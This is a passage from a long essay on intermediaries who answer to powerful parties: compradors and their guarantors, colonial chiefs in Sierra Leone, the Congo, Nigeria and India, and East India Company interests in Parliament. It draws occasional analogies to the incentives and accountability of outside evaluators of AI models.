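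The guarantor had good reason to watch the comprador. Unlike the foreign manager, he could usually read the comprador's letters and hear gossip about his debts. But a guarantor could not always prevent a loss. Zheng Guanying, a comprador at the British firm Butterfield & Swire, left in the early 1880s and stood guarantor for his successor, Yang Guixuan, who ran up a large deficit. When Zheng passed through Hong Kong in 1885, the firm had him detained over the debt, and it took him most of a year to get free.

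Guarantors were also likely to run out of money when firms needed them most. Compradors tended to recommend people from their own home district, and many came from a single county near Macau. They invested together and used the same local banks, so a financial crash could ruin a comprador and his guarantors in the same week. Five guarantors with shares in the same bank therefore gave a firm much less protection than five with separate investments.

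### Whom a guarantee protects

The comprador's bond was a promise to the foreign firm. If he helped the firm overcharge Chinese customers, the firm lost nothing and had no reason to claim on the bond. In the inequality for overseers, the bond raised F, the penalty for silence, only for things he hid from the firm. F stayed at zero for things he hid from the Chinese public, however large the bond was. Even a well-designed guarantee that kept a comprador honest with the firm could therefore leave him free to mislead everyone else.

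Under an older Chinese system, the broker's guarantee protected the state as well as the trade. Before 1842, foreigners at Canton could trade only through a licensed guild of merchants, the Cohong. For each foreign ship, a member of the guild guaranteed to the Chinese government, with his own property, that the ship's duties would be paid and its crew would behave.

Members of the Cohong also owed money to British merchants. They shared liability for one another's debts, but several became insolvent, and the treaty of 1842 required the Chinese government to pay three million dollars to settle what they owed. The British argued that China should answer for the debts because it had forced them to deal only with the guild. There is some logic in this, but the Chinese public, who had not borrowed the money, ended up paying the brokers' foreign creditors after losing a war.

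The effect of a guarantee therefore depends on who can claim the money and for what. An AI company might make an outside evaluator liable for damages if confidential test results leaked. That would protect the company but could make the evaluator more cautious about telling the public anything. A bond that a public regulator could claim if the evaluator hid a serious fault would be closer to the Cohong's promise to the state. The bond's insurer would have a reason to check the evaluator's work beforehand. But once the evaluator had hidden a fault, the insurer would save money if nobody found out, so the regulator would still need its own source of information.

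### From job title to accusation

Hoffman's essay *Compradorization* (March 2026, revised July) traces how "comprador" became a political term in the 1920s. The treaties left foreigners in China under their own countries' laws and limited China's control over its tariffs, while foreign powers took little responsibility for governing the interior. By 1925 Mao Zedong was writing about a "comprador class" whose interests lay with foreign capital, which he distinguished from a "national bourgeoisie" that wanted to develop China itself. By 1928 this distinction was standard in the Comintern, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties.

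In the mid-twentieth century, the economists Samir Amin and André Gunder Frank and the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein applied the term "comprador" to elites in Africa and Latin America. It now covered any local elite whose prosperity depended on foreign capital, including ministers and bankers who had never worked for a foreign firm. The term still carried the suspicion of divided loyalty, but it no longer referred to someone under a contract with a guarantor and deposit.

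Historians of the actual compradors have objected that many do not fit the accusation. Hao stresses that they supplied capital and managers for China's first modern enterprises. Tong King-sing was comprador to the British firm Jardine Matheson for ten years before he took charge of the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company in 1873. His work for Jardine had taught him how to compete with foreigners. The company competed with foreign steamship lines and in 1877 bought the fleet of an American-owned rival. Zheng Guanying, who lost most of a year over his successor's debts, became a well-known reformer and urged China to fight the foreign powers through commerce. In Hong Kong, compradors were among the founders of the Tung Wah Hospital, which cared for poor Chinese patients and came to represent the Chinese community to the colonial government.

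This evidence is biased towards rich and successful compradors, because they are the ones historians can follow. Investors who were independent of foreign firms did not always serve the public interest, either. Xu Run, another former comprador, helped Tong to run the steamship company and used its money for his own property speculation. The Shanghai crash of 1883 exposed him and he lost his post. His victims this time were a Chinese company and its shareholders. Still, the careers of Tong and Zheng are evidence against the view that anyone who has prospered as a broker will go on defending the foreign side. They were able to change sides because they had acquired money, skills and contacts that no foreign firm could take back. In the terms used for overseers, the value of access (A) had fallen.

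### Hoffman's version of the argument

Hoffman sees nothing intrinsically wrong with a merchant employing a local agent, but objects when foreign investors' interests diverge from the population's and the agent's prosperity depends on widening the gap. The essay is about economic development and does not discuss AI. Its main examples are officials in poor countries who negotiate mining or oil concessions. Some take bribes disguised as consulting fees. Others have learned, in foreign graduate schools or in training programmes run by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to regard terms that favour foreign companies as sensible policy. Hoffman considers the second kind of influence more mature because officials who already agree do not need to be paid.

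It is also much harder to prove, since an official may accept a foreign company's terms because the training was misleading or because the terms are the best available. Hoffman compares Norway, which saved its oil revenue in a fund now worth about two trillion dollars, with Nigeria, where military governments stole much of theirs. The comparison supports the claim that institutions matter more than oil, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from what officials learned abroad.

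Hoffman uses the ideas of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to describe the people involved. The corrupt minister knows that the official story is false and exploits it, the radical critic turns protest into a performance, and the IMF economist's training keeps the awkward question from ever occurring to them. The essay gives little evidence that real ministers and economists think this way. Its account of the economist is also nearly impossible to refute, because any sincere disagreement can be treated as another symptom.

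Hoffman says that many IMF economists have privately considered the possibility that their loan conditions served foreign extraction, and some have written this in memoirs. But they avoid saying it at a time and in a form that would oblige them, or anyone listening, to act. An AI evaluator could likewise admit in private that a model worries them but leave the worry out of the report.

Hoffman also criticizes people who denounce compradors. Some local elites used the language of economic independence to protect their own patronage networks from competition. China made "comprador" an insult but later opened special economic zones to foreign capital, this time under Chinese law and on terms meant to bring knowledge into the country. On this account, officials needed to be able to judge a foreign offer by what it did for their own country and refuse it if necessary.

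Advisers from the richer country can have divided loyalties too. In the 1990s, the US government paid a Harvard institute to help Russia build a market economy. Jonathan Hay, who led the institute's team in Moscow, invested personally in Russian markets that he was supposed to help regulate impartially. The US government investigated the institute and ended its contracts, and in 2005 Harvard paid the government $26.5 million to settle the case. None of that money went to the Russians the advice was meant to help.

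## Chiefs who owed their office to colonial recognition

The colonial government that recognised a chief in British Africa could also depose him, and he would then lose his salary, his court and his say over land all at once. He had less to fall back on than Tong King-sing, who kept his money, skills and contacts when he left Jardine Matheson.

*Indirect rule* was colonial government through recognised or appointed local rulers. It saved the cost of sending officials to every village. The British stated it most clearly as a doctrine, though French administrators reshaped rural government in Africa in similar ways. The best-known manual is *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (Lugard 1926, first published in 1922), by Frederick Lugard, a former governor of Nigeria. Lugard wrote that a chief had "no right to place and power" if he failed to serve the government properly.

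The governor confirmed each new ruler and could depose him for misrule or another "adequate cause". In northern Nigeria, a new emir, or Muslim ruler, received a staff of office topped with a silver or brass crown. The staff showed the peasants that his power came from the government, which would support him in using it. He swore on the Koran to obey the governor's lawful commands and to rule his people justly, but his people could not enforce the second promise.

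Lugard also wanted the British to stay in the background. An emir had to follow the British Resident's advice on general policy, but he issued the orders as his own. The governor set the general rate of tax, but the emir's agents assessed and collected it, so it appeared to be the emir's tax. His salary came from a local treasury that kept up to half the proceeds, so that taxpayers would not see him as a government employee. An emir who disliked a policy could therefore hardly tell his subjects that it came from the British.

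Lugard expected the rulers' personal interests to merge quickly with Britain's, because a revolt against the British would overthrow the rulers too. He thought this would protect the government from surprises, since rulers were bound to hear of any discontent and would want to report it. This is plausible when people are angry with the British, but a chief whose subjects are angry with him has good reason to keep quiet about it. Lugard saw that the alliance made it more important to check the rulers for abuses, and he gave this job to British officers. These officers worked for the government whose interests the rulers were supposed to share, and colonial auditors had no control over the local treasuries.

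### Checks that disappeared in Sierra Leone

In 1920 the governor of Sierra Leone said that nine-tenths of its people enjoyed autonomy under "their own elected chiefs". *Chiefs* (Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson, 2013 working paper; journal article 2014) describes how these elections worked. Britain declared a protectorate over the interior in 1896 and put a paramount chief, who served for life, in charge of tax, land and legal disputes in each chiefdom. At the turn of the century, about 5 to 15 headmen and lesser chiefs elected him, and only members of recognised "ruling families" could stand.

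Before the protectorate, someone in a dispute with their king could appeal to a neighbouring king, and nobody considered this an insult to the first. The neighbour did not owe his position to the king whose judgment he reviewed. Under British rule, the paramount chief became the highest authority in local civil disputes, and an appeal to a neighbouring ruler carried less weight.

The government could still punish a chief who opposed it. Chief Joseh of Koya signed a treaty in 1890 that paid him £10 a year as long as he met its terms, which included keeping the roads clean. In 1898 he joined a rebellion against the protectorate, which had begun to tax houses. British forces burned his town, and the government deposed and imprisoned him, though he was back in office the next year.

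His subjects' complaints had no comparable force behind them, and five years after Sierra Leone became independent, officials were still protecting him from the people he governed. In 1966, councillors from part of Yawbeko chiefdom wrote to the government that Paramount Chief Joe Jangba had taken their land and made people work unpaid on roads that would benefit his farms. They said that those who resisted faced beatings, illegal fines and the chiefdom lock-up. The district officer closed the matter and reported that he had "severely warned the petitioners", who then had to sign an apology.

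Chiefs also had considerable control over public money. In 1948, Sierra Leone's chiefdom administrations raised £134,302 and spent 58% of it on administration, mostly on payments to chiefs, other office holders and members of the courts. They spent 4.6% on education, and 72 of the 128 administrations with surviving estimates set aside nothing for it.

### Counting the ruling families

All paramount chiefs in Sierra Leone depended on official recognition, but some had more rivals. Acemoglu and colleagues used the number of ruling families in a chiefdom as a measure of competition. A candidate with many rivals has to win over more people, and a family that governs badly is more likely to lose the next election. In Sogbini, for example, one family had held the office since the first treaty with the British. It lost the December 2009 election to the only other ruling family, and local people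 said the previous chief had spent more time drinking than governing.

No official list of families existed, so the researchers sent teams to all 149 chiefdoms in 2011 to interview elders and local oral historians. Each chiefdom had between 1 and 12 families, with an average of 4. They then compared these numbers with census and survey data on the people born or living in each chiefdom.

They used the logarithm of the number of families, which treats going from one family to two the same as going from six to twelve. The estimated effect on literacy was 0.046 per unit of the logarithm. The quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest families averaged 1.8, and the quarter with the most averaged 7.7. The logarithm rises by about 1.45 between the two, so the estimated difference in literacy is 1.45 × 0.046 = 0.067, or about 7 percentage points. The table gives other results for the same change. The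 last three figures apply this calculation to the published estimates.

| Outcome | Change from 1.8 to 7.7 ruling families |
|---|---|
| Literacy | +7 points |
| Work outside farming | +2.3 points |
| Severe or moderate anaemia in children under five | −13 points |
| Right of people born elsewhere to sell their farmland | +10 points |
| Attendance at community meetings | −12 points |
| Membership of a labour gang | −10 points |
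| Joining in to clear bush from the roads | −12 points |

These differences are large, given that only about a third of people in the chiefdoms could read and 11% worked outside farming, but they depend on statistical adjustments. Without adjustments, literacy was 31% in the chiefdoms with the fewest families and 33% in those with the most. The 7-point gap appears when the researchers compare chiefdoms in the same district and adjust for differences such as age, sex and ethnicity. Comparing within districts is reasonable because districts differ in many ways that have nothing to do with chiefs.

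Acemoglu and colleagues tested in several ways whether the number of ruling families reflected how rich a place was before the British arrived. They traced the histories of six chiefdoms and found that accidents of birth often determined the number. Simbaru has one ruling family because its first recognised chief's line never lacked a male heir. Bagbo's founder had no sons, so the office passed to his aide and then to a daughter's son, and both men's families became ruling families.

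The researchers also found no significant relationship between the number of families and British tax assessments from 1898 to 1902. However, they could match only 87 chiefdoms and the margins of error were wide, so the test could have missed a relationship. The number of families was also unrelated to mining permits in the 1930s and to distance from the coast, navigable rivers and old trade routes. Chiefdoms with more families were slightly closer to the railway and the main towns. The researchers estimated that geography could account for about a fifth of the apparent effect on primary schooling, and most results held when they controlled for geography.

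The main results held after the researchers allowed for whether a person belonged to a ruling family or lived with a village headman. People were also no more likely to have such connections where there were more ruling families. Both findings count against the explanation that more ruling families give more people a relative in power, so that favours spread more widely but chiefs govern no better.

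Access to land is the most likely explanation for at least some of the effect. A paramount chief is the legal "custodian of the land", and people born outside the chiefdom are especially dependent on him. Where there were fewer ruling families, farmers more often had to ask a chief for permission to use their plots.

### Why people respected the least constrained chiefs

The last rows of the table seem to contradict the first. Where chiefs had few rivals, schooling and health were worse, but people went to more meetings, joined more groups and did more unpaid work for the community. They were also more likely to agree that Sierra Leoneans should have "more respect for authority" and less likely to say that citizens should question their leaders more. Someone who judged chiefs by public participation and respect would have rated many of the worst-governed places highest.

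Acemoglu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chiefs have captured civic life. Villagers can use a meeting to question a chief, but a chief can also use it to tell them what to do. The researchers cite the anthropologist William Murphy, who found that elites in Sierra Leone made the real decisions in private and then used community meetings to create an appearance of consensus. One paramount chief told the researchers "if I say left they go left" when explaining how he influenced national elections.

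People may also have sensible reasons for supporting a chief who governs badly. Suppose a farmer has spent ten years doing favours for the chief and can now count on keeping a good field. If a rival takes over or the chief loses his power over land, the farmer may have to start again. So the farmer would sincerely defend the chief's authority in a survey, even if everyone in the village would be better off with a weaker chief.

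Villagers might instead organise more to defend themselves against a powerful chief. The researchers reject this explanation because villagers in the same places also expressed more favourable attitudes to authority. It is harder to rule out that they expressed those attitudes out of fear. The survey asked about "authority" in general, which made the question less threatening, but a villager might still hesitate to tell a stranger that people should challenge their leaders. Whether or not the answers were sincere, they would be a poor guide to how well chiefs behaved.

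This matters well beyond Sierra Leone. Acemoglu and colleagues cite surveys across Africa in which 61% of people expressed considerable trust in traditional leaders, compared with 51% for local government officials, and 58% wanted traditional leaders to have more influence. Some of these leaders may deserve that trust, but it doesn't show that people can hold a leader accountable for letting them down.

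The same caution applies to overseers of AI. An evaluator might have public trust, well-attended consultations and warm testimonials from civil society groups. If those groups depend on the evaluator for grants, invitations or early information, their support is weak evidence that it reports honestly. We would learn more from knowing whether anyone could replace the evaluator after a bad report, and whether this had ever happened.

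### Rubber companies and village chiefs in the Congo

The Congo Free State, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, exclusive rights to collect rubber in large areas of the north. Men had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area meant spending ten days out of fourteen in the forest. Armed sentries, who usually came from other regions, whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short.

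The companies enforced the quotas through village chiefs. They could imprison a chief whose village had not delivered enough, and in July 1902 they held 44 chiefs from around one trading post. They killed chiefs who refused to cooperate and replaced them with compliant outsiders. Each village also had a head sentry called the *kapita*, a word that now means "chief" in the local language, Lingala. The *kapita* humiliated the established leaders and took over some of their duties, such as settling disputes.

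Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021) uses the companies' boundaries to estimate the concessions' long-run effects. Europeans knew little of the interior in 1892, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins. Villages just inside and just outside a boundary should therefore have been much alike before the companies came. If people's lives now differ sharply at the boundary, the concession is a likely cause. Lowes and Montero checked that the two sides were similar in rainfall, altitude, suitability for malaria and, as far as records allow, earlier population and exposure to the slave trade.

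Surveys from 2007 and 2014 showed that people just inside the old concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, in a region where the average was about five. They were roughly 26% less wealthy, and women and children were shorter for their age. River basins might have lasting effects of their own, so the researchers repeated the comparison for the country's other major basins, and most showed smaller differences.

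The evidence on chiefs comes from a survey of 520 people in Gemena, a town near the concession boundary where almost everyone's family had come from somewhere else. About half traced their origins to villages inside a concession. Chiefs in those villages were 35 percentage points less likely to be elected than chiefs in villages outside, and more likely to inherit their office. They also took less responsibility for tasks such as maintaining roads and schools and settling disputes. The estimate for elections is based on only 255 answers. Its direction is much more certain than its size, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 60 percentage points.

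Limited records on the ethnic groups in the area suggest that nearly all had hereditary headmen on both sides of the line before 1892, so the companies probably did not abolish elections in these villages. More likely, many villages outside later began to elect their chiefs and fewer inside did. Colonial officials sometimes gave medals to chiefs as proof that they belonged to a ruling lineage, which would have made it harder for anyone else to compete.

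Unlike in Sierra Leone, less accountable chiefs were not clearly more respected. Lowes and Montero found no significant difference in attitudes to chiefs, either in direct questions or in a word-sorting test meant to detect attitudes that people might not admit. But people from the concessions trusted others more, felt closer to them and were more willing to say that income should be shared. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another because their leaders could not protect them, and that this mutual help later reduced the pressure on bad chiefs.

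The study can't show how much harm came from the change in chiefs, because the concessions also brought killing, hunger and forced labour. It compares villages inside the boundary, which suffered all of these, with villages outside, which were also under colonial rule but suffered less of them. It does establish fairly well that 14 years of company rule left effects that people could still feel a century later, including unelected, less helpful chiefs.

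### The Women's War of 1929

Many communities in south-eastern Nigeria had no single ruler through whom the British could govern, so officials appointed "warrant chiefs", named after the certificate, or warrant, that gave them their authority. These chiefs sat on new "native courts" and enforced government orders. Some had little standing among the people they judged. Lugard warned that an unpopular chief would struggle to assert his authority and would be afraid to check abuses in case he lost his supporters.

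The government began taxing men in the region in the late 1920s, and a rumour spread that it would tax women too. *Tax and Women* (2022) identifies this as the immediate cause of the revolt but lists several others. Women were getting low prices for palm produce while imported goods cost more, and traders had begun buying by weight instead of by measure. People also resented persecution and corruption in the native courts. *Riot or Rebellion* (Trask, 2004) quotes the historian Adu Boahen, who blamed direct taxation, the new courts and "especially" the warrant chiefs.

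The revolt began in November 1929 at Oloko, where a schoolteacher called Emeruwa was counting people and property for the warrant chief Okuga. Women marched to both men's compounds, singing and dancing, carrying palm fronds and wearing white chalk. The University of Kent's *The ‘Women’s War’, 1929* describes their method as "sitting on a man", a custom by which women shamed a man who had wronged them. According to History Today's *The Women’s War Breaks Out*, the district officer, Captain John Hill, tried to calm them by imprisoning Emeruwa and Okuga, but this only encouraged them.

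BlackPast's *Aba Women's Riots (November-December 1929)* reports that at least 25,000 women took part over two months. They attacked native courts, European shops and a bank, and released prisoners from jails. Troops fired on the women on eight occasions, killing 55 and wounding more than 50 others.

The first official inquiry, in January 1930, was haphazard. Davies, in *The Aba Women's Rebellion*, writes that a second commission heard 485 witnesses over 38 days from March. Only about 100 were women, although the revolt was a women's revolt. The rest were local men and colonial officials, some of whom had good reason to defend what they had done. The commission recommended punishments as well as reforms, which probably discouraged the women who had taken part from speaking freely.

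The women nevertheless got the government to drop its plans to tax market women. BlackPast reports that the authorities curbed the chiefs' power, while History Today says the warrant-chief system and its courts were dismantled. In the following years the government replaced many individual chiefs with councils and larger panels of judges, which were closer to how these communities had settled matters before.

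Lugard had assumed that chiefs would tell the government about discontent, but a warrant chief who reported that people hated the native courts would have been reporting a complaint against himself. The government learned how angry the women were from the women themselves, after they lost patience with complaining through the chiefs and courts. Until then, an official might easily have mistaken the quiet in these districts for consent.

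The revolt also shows how difficult and dangerous it can be for people to remove their chiefs when they have no lawful way to do it. In Sogbini, a rival family could defeat a bad chief's relatives at an election, but in south-eastern Nigeria women had to risk being shot. Even then, the chiefs lost their power only because the British decided that keeping them caused too much trouble. A smaller or more scattered group with the same grievances might have achieved nothing.

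### Princes and public services in India

In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, Iyer (2010) found that direct colonial rule was worse for the population than indirect rule, though the African cases might suggest the opposite. Indian kings ruled about 45% of the territory and 23% of the population of the British Empire in India in 1911. Britain controlled their defence and foreign policy but mostly let them run their own states. Iyer compared these areas with the directly ruled ones several decades after independence, when all had the same system of government.

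The British tended to annex good farmland, and the districts they ruled directly had about 40% more rain than the others, so a simple comparison would mislead. Iyer instead used the timing of rulers' deaths. Between 1848 and 1856, the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, refused to recognise adopted heirs and tried to annex any state whose ruler died without a natural heir. A state whose childless king died in 1850 was therefore likely to come under direct rule, but if he had died in 1860, his adopted heir would have succeeded him. The timing of a king's death should not otherwise affect how many schools the area had in 1981.

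Eight states had such a death under Dalhousie, and Britain successfully annexed four of them. It annexed only three of the other 65. Iyer used these deaths to isolate the effect of direct rule and estimated that directly ruled districts had 37% fewer villages with middle schools in 1981 and 1991, 46% fewer with good roads, and 70% fewer with a local health subcentre. In the early 1990s, these districts also had about 40% more poverty and 33% higher infant mortality.

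Iyer tested whether a ruler's death without an heir was harmful in itself, for example by causing a struggle for the throne. Such deaths between 1858 and 1884, after Britain had stopped annexing states on these grounds, made little difference to most public services, though primary schools were an exception. The more serious weakness is that the results depend heavily on four annexed states. When Iyer compared districts only within the same modern Indian state, the overall gap in public services linked to an heirless death shrank from about 5 percentage points to just over 1.

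Two differences could explain why kings who depended on British approval provided more schools than British officials. Kings had longer to see the results. The average state had between four and five kings from 1858 to 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general. In 1936, two-thirds of district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. Kings also had more to lose. Britain deposed rulers in 21 of the 71 states Iyer studied for misrule serious enough to provoke widespread protest, usually replacing them with a relative. The usual penalty for a bad British officer was a transfer to another district.

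The states where Britain deposed a ruler later did no better than the directly ruled districts. Iyer takes this as evidence that the quality of colonial government had lasting effects. The finding also fits the idea that fear of removal made the other rulers govern well, but doesn't prove it, because the deposed rulers may have been worse to begin with.

By contrast, Gasparyan (2024) found that indirect rule had mostly negative long-term effects on public services in one Indian region, based on a comparison of places on either side of the old borders between directly and indirectly ruled territory. Gasparyan attributes this to colonial officials being supervised more strictly than the princes, because the officials' superiors expected them to extract resources. Supervision meant to secure revenue could thus have left behind useful public services. The effects may also fade, since Iyer concluded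 in a later paper with more recent data that well-targeted policies can eventually overcome the influence of colonial institutions.

### Chiefs who help to deliver services

The political scientist Kate Baldwin makes a more general case for unelected chiefs, calling them "development brokers", in *The Paradox of Traditional Chiefs in Democratic Africa* (2016). A government can pay for a school or a well, but it often needs villagers to agree on a site, contribute labour and look after the result. A chief who expects to live in the village for life can organise this more easily than a member of parliament who lives in the capital and may lose the next election. The chief will also benefit from the school or well.

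Much of Baldwin's evidence comes from Zambia, where communities tended to get more local projects when their chief had a strong relationship with their member of parliament. This gives voters a good reason to follow their chief's advice at elections even if they aren't afraid of anyone, since they may expect a politician who gets on with the chief to do more for them.

The chief in Sierra Leone who told people to vote left or right may have had this kind of influence, or something closer to control. We can't tell which from his remark, or from a survey showing that villagers respect him, without also looking at what the villagers got in return. Acemoglu and colleagues found evidence that people in Sierra Leone with the least constrained chiefs got less schooling and had sicker children.

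### When dependence on a ruler did less harm

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Acemoglu and colleagues compared chiefs who had many rivals with chiefs who had few. Iyer compared kings with British officials, and Baldwin compared chiefs with politicians trying to manage without them. A chief with few rivals could govern worse than one with many and still do more for a village than an official who leaves within a year. The findings are therefore more compatible than they appear, though Iyer's and Gasparyan's results for India remain hard to reconcile.

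The cases also suggest some conditions under which an intermediary who depends on a powerful party might still serve the people below them. These conditions are inferences, and none of the studies tests them together.

What the powerful party punishes probably matters most. The rubber companies jailed chiefs for delivering too little rubber, so a chief who protected his village risked jail. Britain deposed Indian kings when misrule led to widespread protest, so a king had a reason to avoid provoking his subjects. Both answered to a more powerful party, but in terms of the earlier inequality, the kings faced a penalty for harming the people they ruled, while the Congo chiefs faced one for helping them.

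Intermediaries who can compel more cooperation also have less reason to offer anything in return for it. Baldwin's chiefs have to persuade villagers to help build a school, whereas a paramount chief in Sierra Leone could order unpaid labour and decide who farmed which field, and the rubber companies' sentries had guns.

Long tenure may have encouraged Indian kings to invest in schools, but it can't be enough by itself, because Sierra Leone's paramount chiefs also served for life. If tenure helps, it probably does so only when officeholders can still lose their posts for serving people badly.

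Competition for the office of chief seems to help, provided that the rivals need the right people's support. Even in Sierra Leone, where a small elite chose the chief, chiefdoms with more ruling families had better schooling and health. In AI oversight, a public body could let several qualified organisations compete to evaluate a model and choose the one with the best record of finding faults. If the AI company chose instead, competition might have the opposite effect, because each organisation would know that a more agreeable one could replace it.

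## Officials and legislators with a stake in what they oversaw

Members of a public body that chooses overseers may gain when those overseers are lenient. When the British Parliament began to supervise the East India Company in the 1760s, some legislators owned Company stock or had made their money in India. In New Zealand in the 1840s, the official whose job was to protect Māori also had orders to buy their land for the Crown.

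### The East India interest in the Commons

Parliament held the first of several inquiries into the Company in 1767, two years after the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. That year the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 annually, which gave the government a share in the revenue too. Few members knew much about India. *The policy-makers* (Bowen, 2009) found that only 19 of those elected in 1768 had ever been there, and seven of them were directors of the Company.

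The public worried more about the nabobs who came home rich. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes a fear that nabobs, their agents and the politicians they bribed would form an unbeatable party in the Commons. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, counted 18 nabobs in the Commons in November 1783. With their relatives and allies, this "Indian interest" had 31 members. Another 27 belonged to a "City and Shipping interest" of directors, shipowners and bankers who had risen through the Company's business in London. Together the two groups held about a tenth of the 558 seats.

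The table shows which side these members took under two opposing governments. Charles James Fox and Lord North led the government in November 1783, and William Pitt led the one that won the election of spring 1784. Members of the Arcot group had lent money to an Indian ruler or acted for those who had, and they also appear in the other rows. Some members took no clear side.

| Group | Nov. 1783: members | For government | Against | After 1784 election: members | For government | Against |
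|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian interest | 31 | 20 | 7 | 32 | 17 | 7 |
| City and Shipping interest | 27 | 21 | 6 | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Arcot creditors and agents | 14 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 11 | 3 |

Other members owned stock but had no further connection with the Company. Philips thought there were rarely more than 100 at any time between 1780 and 1834. Adding them to the 58 in the table gives about 160 at most, or less than 30% of the House. Dalrymple's figure of 40% for 1772 would mean about 220 members. Some members may have sold their stock after the Company's financial crisis that year, or the higher figure may be wrong.

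### What Parliament changed and what it left alone

The crisis of 1772 forced the government to act. Parliamentary committees severely criticised the Company, and North, the prime minister, argued that the Crown would govern its territory better than the directors did, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. But his Regulating Act of 1773 left the directors in charge. It created a governor-general and council in Bengal with some authority over Madras and Bombay, gave directors four-year terms, and raised the amount of stock shareholders needed to vote in the Company's ballots. Members of Parliament could still own stock, sit as directors and vote on Company business.

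Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* attributes the compromise partly to the influence that members with large financial stakes in the Company had on North. Bowen attributes it to most members knowing little about India and regarding its problems as the Company's own affair. It is hard to say which mattered more, because members who owned stock and members who knew little about India both had reason to leave the directors alone.

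The new arrangement worked badly. Dasgupta's *Relations of the Governor General and Council With the Governor and Council* describes ten years of quarrels between Bengal and Madras, which ended in 1783 and 1784 with Madras refusing to obey orders that exceeded Bengal's legal powers.

In November 1783 Fox introduced bills to put the Company under seven commissioners, all of them friends or supporters of the government. This was when members with a stake in the Company were most likely to vote as a block, but they split. Before Fox introduced the bills, 41 of the 58 East India members supported him. Twelve then deserted, which left him with half of the group, and the bills passed the Commons comfortably. The Company's shareholders, meeting separately, opposed them almost unanimously. The House of Lords rejected the bills in December after the king made his disapproval known.

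The nabobs and the shareholders probably differed because they had different things to lose. A retired official who had put his Indian fortune into an English estate could accept a weaker Company, whereas a shipowner who relied on its contracts might not. This is an inference, but it would explain why the feared East India party never quite formed.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control of six members of the Privy Council, the monarch's formal advisers. The Board could alter the directors' orders on civil and military government, and shareholders could no longer overturn a decision on which the Board and the directors agreed. The Act also gave the governor-general firmer authority over Madras. The directors kept control of the Company's trade and most of its appointments.

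Historians disagree about how much the Act changed. Bains (2023), in *The Board of Control for India Affairs*, calls it a radical break that ended Company rule in all but name. Philips also thinks it brought the Company's political conduct under the national government, but considers it a "clever, dishonest bill" that was vague about who could do what. For example, directors who thought the Board had exceeded its powers could appeal to the Privy Council, to which all six Board members belonged. The Act also let members of Parliament keep their interests in the Company. A creditor pressing a claim now had to persuade a small group of ministers.

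### The Nawab's creditors

Muhammad Ali, the Nawab of Arcot, ruled the Carnatic, the region around Madras, under British protection. He owed the Company money for its troops and borrowed from the Company's employees to pay it. Menon reports in *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis of the Eighteenth Century* that these lenders charged him 36% a year at first, then 25% and 20%. He let them collect the taxes of whole districts as security. The employees were therefore competing with their employer for the same revenue, which came from the peasants of the Carnatic.

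The earliest of the three main loans, consolidated in 1767, stood at £880,000. When the Company ordered the interest cut to 10%, the Nawab feared that his lenders would abandon him, so he added the arrears, with interest at 20%, to the principal. The 10% then applied to this larger sum. Menon doubts that the Nawab ever received even £100,000 in cash. If that is right, the yearly interest of £88,000 nearly equalled everything the creditors had handed over.

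The directors learned of this loan only in 1769. They dismissed the council that governed Madras and ordered an inquiry, but the creditors pressured the shareholders, who cancelled the inquiry. John Call, who had been one of the creditors' trustees in Madras, was by 1784 a member of Parliament and their most active agent in England.

Richard Atkinson, the London agent of the most notorious creditor, Paul Benfield, was even better placed. During 1784 he became a director of the Company and a member of Parliament. He also managed Pitt's dealings with the factions in the Company. Henry Dundas, who ran the Board of Control from the start, relied on Atkinson for advice about the directors.

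Pitt's Act told the directors to investigate the debts and arrange payment of those that seemed valid. Philips traces what happened to this instruction:

1. In April 1784, before the Act existed, Call privately suggested to Pitt that the debts be divided into three classes.
2. While the bill was still a draft, Dundas showed it to Call and discussed the clause on the debts with him.
3. In September the directors drafted an order for Madras to examine the debts and pay only the legal ones.
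4. On 8 October the Board rewrote the order. It recognised all the debts as just, used Call's three classes, and set aside £480,000 a year to pay them.

The directors accepted two of the loans but wanted an inquiry into the last, which had been consolidated in 1777 against their orders. Benfield and Call's brother held the major share of it. Call estimated it at £2,560,000, more than half of the official total of £4,440,000. Even the creditors' agents had admitted in August that some of it had a weaker claim on the Company's help than the other two loans. Dundas conceded that its origin was "obscure" but replied that reopening the subject would harm Madras and that the Nawab had acknowledged all his debts.

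Dundas had a point about Madras, where quarrels over the debts had disrupted the government for twenty years. But the Nawab's word was very unreliable. He also owed the Company large sums and could play one set of claims off against the other. If he expected his subjects to pay, he had little reason to dispute what his creditors claimed. Philips concludes that he and his creditors were in collusion.

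Edmund Burke and Fox asked the Commons for the papers on 28 February 1785. The Commons refused by 164 votes to 69, and a director, possibly Laurence Sulivan, then leaked the papers to a publisher, who printed them. Burke published his attack, *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the Motion Made for Papers*, with an appendix of documents. He accused ministers of using Atkinson to buy the creditors' support at the election. He criticized the 1767 loan least, but still said it involved "the most enormous usury". He calculated that the settlement gave Benfield an income of £35,520 a year.

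Philips believes there was a bargain. He notes that Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, later told Dundas that he had agreed to pay "fraudulent and infamous claims" only "because you could not help it". Dundas himself said in 1802 that he had been "under the necessity" of confirming the debts. The voting figures are less conclusive. Half of the Arcot group elected in 1784 were new, but of the 14 members who sat in the Commons both before and after the election, 11 supported the government each time. The group may just have preferred to be on good terms with whoever was in power.

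The timing gives Burke's charge some support. In January 1784 Pitt lost an earlier India bill by 222 votes to 214. Five members changing sides would have saved it, so fourteen votes were valuable then. By February 1785 he had a secure majority, and the creditors could all have abstained without changing the result of the vote on the papers. If ministers promised the creditors anything, they probably did so while Pitt was still weak.

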